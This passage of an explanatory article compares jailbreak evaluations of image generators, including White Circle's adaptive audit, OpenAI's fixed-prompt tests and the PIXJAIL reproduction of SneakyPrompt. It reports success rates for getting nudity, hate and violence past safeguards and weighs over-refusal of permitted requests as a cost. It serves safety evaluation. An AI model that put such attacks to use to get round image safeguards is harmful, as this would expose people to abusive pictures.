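Nudity was also one of the harder subjects to obtain. For most other subjects, White Circle estimated the success rate by multiplying Gemini's flag rate by its precision as a judge on a labelled sample. The estimates for GPT-Image-2 were 7.4 percent for suicide, 11.2 percent for self-injury, 19.1 percent for graphic violence and 31.0 percent for hate. For Nano Banana 2, they ranged from 9.0 percent for suicide to 47.0 percent for self-injury.

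These estimates are less reliable than the nudity rates. Multiplying by precision removes the expected false alarms but does not add the violations that Gemini missed. For hate and suicide on the two newer systems, the precision figure came from a single annotator who labelled 30 high-scoring pictures in each case. With so few labels, and so little agreement about hate, the true rates could be quite different.

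### The same attack under different tests

Results for SneakyPrompt, an older attack, show how much a success rate depends on the test. MIT Technology Review's *Text-to-image AI models can be tricked into generating disturbing images* (2023) described it as an automated method from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities that got forbidden pictures from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Its developers reported a bypass rate of about 57 percent on DALL-E 2.

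In *PIXJAIL*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SneakyPrompt and ten other published methods. They first reproduced each paper's original test as closely as possible, then tested all the methods with the same data, filters and judges. In the reproduced test, SneakyPrompt had a bypass rate of 100 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as its developers had reported. In the shared test, its success rate was 53.0 percent. The model was the same in both tests, so better safeguards can't explain the drop.

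SneakyPrompt's success rate was 57 percent on DALL-E 2 but 0.0 percent on GPT-Image-2, and White Circle got no successes with it on DALL-E 3. The drop probably reflects real improvements in OpenAI's defences against this attack, although the DALL-E 2 figure counted bypasses, while the later tests also judged the pictures.

All 11 methods had success rates between 0.0 and 3.9 percent on GPT-Image-2. Their average rates on the three versions of Stable Diffusion tested were 65 to 75 percent. Open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion are convenient for research because anyone can run them cheaply, but results from them are evidently a poor guide to how well jailbreaks work on a protected commercial service.

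Low rates for old methods don't show that GPT-Image-2 resists new ones. Operators can study and block published attacks, so an attack tends to become less useful as a test once it is well known. White Circle's 3.3 percent for nudity came from a method designed to adapt to the system, but it isn't directly comparable with the 0.0 to 3.9 percent because the two teams used different prompts, subjects and judges.

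Sheng and colleagues report that their copied tests differed from the original results by an average of 2.1 percentage points, with a median of zero. These figures understate the differences because positive and negative ones partly cancel out. Ignoring the signs, the average difference was about 3.8 points and the median 1.7, which is still close agreement for most methods. The largest difference was 16.1 points, for a method whose developers had not released their code. The researchers suggest that details missing from papers published without code explain much of the error.

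### Did the newer models get better or worse?

OpenAI and White Circle appear to disagree about whether newer generators are safer. OpenAI gave the same adversarial prompts to Images 2.0 and to both versions of Images 2.5: Sunburst, which is more detailed, and Flare, which is faster. The share of prompts that produced a violating picture that no check would have blocked was 1.64 percent for Images 2.0, 1.09 percent for Sunburst and 1.41 percent for Flare. Neither new version's difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant.

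The system card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages are consistent with about 3,100, which would mean that 51, 34 and 44 pictures failed. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is based only on the prompts where two systems had different outcomes. Let b be the number of prompts that failed only on the old system, and c the number that failed only on the new one. If the two systems are equally safe, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

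The fall from 51 failures to 34 would have been significant if Sunburst had failed only on prompts that Images 2.0 also failed, because 17 prompts would have improved and none would have worsened. Since the result was not significant, no more than about ten prompts can have failed on both systems. Most of Sunburst's failures must therefore have been on prompts that Images 2.0 handled safely in the same test. Chance may have decided many of the individual results, or the update may have fixed some weaknesses and introduced others.

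White Circle tested newer models after completing its original study. According to EURweb, which took the figures from the website Startup Fortune, its jailbreak success rate rose from 3.3 percent on GPT-Image-2 to 7.8 percent on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and from 9.5 percent on Google's Nano Banana 2 to 20.7 percent on Nano Banana 2.1.

Both findings could be correct because the tests measure different things. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, which shows how a system handles problems someone has already anticipated. White Circle's method adapts to the system, so it shows what a persistent attacker can find. An update could improve results on the fixed prompts while worsening them on the adaptive test.

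The tests also covered different subjects, with nine categories in OpenAI's overall rate and only nudity in White Circle's comparison. In OpenAI's sexual category, Flare's failure rate was 1.04 percent, about half that of Images 2.0, but this probably represents only two pictures from about 193 prompts. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.7 percent, so OpenAI's test could easily have missed a rise in failures from Images 2.0 to Flare.

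White Circle also counted a prompt as successful if any of its three pictures was explicit, so a rate of 7.8 percent per prompt could mean that as few as 2.6 percent of individual picture attempts succeeded. White Circle sent its prompts through the API, while OpenAI doesn't specify whether its own end-to-end test reproduced the API, ChatGPT or both.

None of this explains why White Circle's own rate more than doubled, assuming it tested both models in the same way. Chance seems an unlikely explanation, since successes rose from about 16 to 39 if it again used about 500 prompts. But chance can't be ruled out, because prompts from one adaptive run resemble each other and a single lucky discovery can produce many successes. Repeating the whole process several times on each model would show how much the results vary.

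Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two explanations that White Circle considers possible but has not established. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the developers may have prioritized capabilities over safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that generators which follow instructions well can look less safe in tests, which fits the first explanation.

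The two companies' results differ far more on hate than on nudity. OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.36 percent on hate for Images 2.0, while White Circle estimates 31.0 percent for GPT-Image-2. An adaptive attack could account for some of the gap, but the companies may also disagree about which pictures are hateful. White Circle is withholding its criteria for hate because it fears misuse, so outsiders can't check whether the pictures it counted as hateful would break OpenAI's policy.

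Both companies have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI sells the generators and chose the prompts, the automated grader and which results to publish. Its figures also draw on pictures that its checks blocked, which outsiders can't see. White Circle's business is AI security, and evidence of failures helps to advertise it. According to Infobae, its founder, Denis Shilov, told Ars Technica that governments should require third-party tests. Such a rule could bring the company more work, but it would also address a real weakness in letting developers grade themselves.

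White Circle plans to release the code for its method, which would let others repeat the comparison, but they would have little time to do so before a newer model replaced the one they were testing. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* dates Images 2.5 to September 8, 2026, eight weeks before Images 2.6.

For Images 2.6, OpenAI tested 3,077 difficult prompts, according to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). Sunburst produced an unblocked violating picture for 1.72 percent of the prompts, and Flare did so for 2.14 percent. OpenAI found no significant overall difference between these versions and those of Images 2.5, although the rates look worse than September's.

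### Refusing too much

The magazine could reduce its attack success rate to zero by refusing every request, so a tester also has to send permitted requests and measure how many the system accepts.

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator on difficult prompts in 2025, adding the chat model's refusals prevented 16 more violations per 1,000 forbidden requests, but the system wrongly refused 85 more of every 1,000 permitted ones.

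Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the forbidden picture is. If forbidden and permitted requests are equally common, the extra refusals are worth having only when a violating picture is at least 85/16, or about 5.3, times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Most people would accept the extra refusals to stop a sexual picture of a classmate, but they might not accept them to stop a slightly too gory monster in a horror comic.

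The chat model's refusals hardly affected everyday requests in OpenAI's test, so wrongful refusals mostly affect people such as a nurse preparing a lesson on wounds. If the system refused everyday requests at the same rate as requests like the nurse's, there would be many more wrongful refusals, because permitted requests are usually far more common than forbidden ones.

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 does not report how often the system refuses permitted requests, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it does so more or less often than its predecessor. More blocking is unlikely to explain the slightly lower failure rates, because the share of adversarial prompts that the system blocked fell from 23.1 percent to 21.9 percent for Sunburst and 19.2 percent for Flare.

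White Circle's audit and the reproduction study measured only attacks. Their rankings show which systems resisted the attacks better, but not whether they did so by also refusing many harmless requests from ordinary users.

### Why Midjourney is missing

Kharlapenko and colleagues left Midjourney out because it has no public API suitable for controlled tests. White Circle's nudity test alone used up to 4,000 calls to each of the main systems tested. An API lets a program send that many prompts, keep the settings fixed and record every result. Doing the same by hand on Midjourney's website would be slow, and the company could suspend the tester for trying to break its rules.

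The reproduction study did not include Midjourney either. It tested GPT-Image-2 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Midjourney therefore has no jailbreak success rate to compare with those for OpenAI and Google, and the lack of a bad result is not evidence that its checks work well.

Midjourney could fill the gap by giving approved researchers an interface for testing, or by publishing results for a fixed set of prompts, as OpenAI does. Giving researchers access would be more informative because they could choose their own prompts and how to judge the images, and could also measure over-refusal.

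### From test rates to everyday use

Success rates from adversarial tests don't show how many violating pictures people obtain, as OpenAI warns about its own figures. Sunburst's 1.09 percent applies only to prompts that OpenAI designed to cause violations, and most users ask for nothing of the kind. OpenAI's users make about 4 billion pictures a week, according to Mediasat, and applying the 1.09 percent to that total would wrongly suggest that almost 44 million of them are violating.

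At this scale, even one rule-breaking picture in a million would mean 4,000 violations a week. OpenAI says it has studied how harm occurs in production, but its system card gives no rate for real use.

OpenAI could estimate the rate of violations from a random sample of pictures. If reviewers examine n pictures and find no violations, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million pictures with no violations.

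Reviewing that many pictures by hand would be impractical, so OpenAI would need an automatic judge to select which ones people review. Even if the judge wrongly flagged only one harmless picture in a thousand, it would flag about 3,000 harmless pictures in a sample with perhaps three real violations. People could check 3,000 pictures, but they would miss any violation the judge had not flagged. To tell jailbreaks from accidents, they would also need to read the prompts and earlier refusals, which would intrude further on users' privacy.
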